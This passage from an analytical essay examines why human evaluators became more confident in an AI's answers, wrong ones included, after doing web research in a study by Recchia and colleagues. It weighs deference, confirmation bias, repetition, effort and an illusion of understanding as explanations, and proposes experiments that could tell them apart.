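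If an evaluator falls back on the AI's record when she can't understand a question, her confidence should move towards her estimate of how often the AI is right. An evaluator who thinks it is right 80% of the time would move up from 65% but down from 90%. Her final ratings on the questions she couldn't understand should therefore cluster around one number. Testing this would require the individual slider positions, because the published averages don't show how the ratings were spread.

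Research could also increase an evaluator's trust in the AI on the question she is judging. For example, she might look up a few Lojban words and find that the AI translated them correctly. She would then be both deferring to the AI and giving too much weight to the individual parts of its answer.

Deference to the AI can't be the whole explanation, because someone who only defers would be equally confident in right and wrong answers, and the evaluators ended up more confident in the right ones.

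### Repetition and effort

Confidence might also rise without new evidence or a change in trust. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. An evaluator who researches an AI's answer may read the same claim in the answer, in her own search terms and on several web pages. The claim will then be familiar to her, even if every page copied it from the same source.

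Effort could have a similar effect. After spending 20 minutes on a question, an evaluator may feel that she should have reached a conclusion, and moving the slider back to 50% would mean admitting she had learned nothing. The researchers told evaluators that it was fine not to find the answer, which should have reduced this pressure. In the second wave, evaluators could also stop early, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

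Repetition should make evaluators more confident in the AI's answer, because they keep seeing it. Effort should make them more confident in whichever answer they already prefer. Neither explanation has direct support in the Recchia study. A test of repetition could have some evaluators spend the 20 minutes rereading and copying out the AI's answer. Others could do equally tiring research on a different question before giving their final rating, which would test for effort.

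### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Hiding the AI's answer until after the research would test several explanations at once. Evaluators would rate the two options, research the question, rate the options again, and then see the AI's answer. The table compares this with two other changes to the experiment. The last column assumes that an illusion of understanding makes people more confident in whatever they already believe.

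| Change to the experiment | If confirmation bias causes the rise | If deference causes it | If an illusion of understanding causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the AI's answer until after the research | Research no longer favours the AI's wrong answers | Confidence in the AI's answer jumps only when evaluators see it | Evaluators still become surer, but of whichever answer they prefer |
| Say that a coin toss picked the suggested answer | Some of the rise remains | The rise disappears | Evaluators become surer of whichever answer they prefer |
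| Give everyone the same balanced set of pages | The rise remains only if evaluators read the pages unevenly | The rise remains if evaluators can't follow the pages | The rise shrinks if the act of searching inflates their sense of knowledge |

Even with the AI's answer hidden, evaluators could grow more confident in it if the web pointed to the same wrong option. The researchers would therefore need questions that people usually get right by searching alone. They would also need questions for which evaluators can't guess the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that an evaluator's expectations about what an AI will say can bias her judgment. For example, an evaluator judging whether a system is safe might assume that it will claim to be. Such expectations are unlikely to matter when the choice is between two Lojban verbs.

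The coin toss would separate confirmation bias from deference. A coin has no record of being right, so nobody should defer to it. But an evaluator who starts from the suggested option may still search for it first and find something in its favour. The research on explaining hypothetical events gives some reason to expect this, since people thought an event more likely after explaining it, even when they knew it was made up.

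Another group could research only claims that don't separate the two options, such as whether the opening words of both Lojban sentences mean "At the funeral, I". Their findings couldn't directly favour either verb. If they still became more confident in the AI's choice, they would be treating support for part of the answer as support for the whole, or trusting the AI more because it got something easy right. Asking them before and after the research how often they think the AI is right on Lojban questions would help distinguish these explanations.

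### How the explanations can work together

The explanations are partly compatible. Trust in the AI may give an evaluator her first reason to prefer its answer. In the drill case, she would read that the wholesaler may withdraw the offer, think this is probably right, and search for the general rule. The pages she finds would confirm that rule. She would then become more confident in the conclusion, and perhaps in the AI's knowledge of law, and so be less likely to look for an exception.

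An illusion of understanding could strengthen this process without starting it. After reading several clear pages about the general rule, she may stop searching because she feels she understands when sellers can withdraw offers. That would make her less likely to correct a mistake she first accepted because she trusted the AI.

If the process works like this, a developer could interrupt it by asking evaluators to research the question before they see the AI's answer. In the Recchia study, the ten people who never saw the answer were about as accurate as those who did, so the delay might not reduce accuracy much, though ten people are too few to be sure. An evaluator who had already found the exception for merchants would have a specific reason to reject the AI's answer when they saw it.
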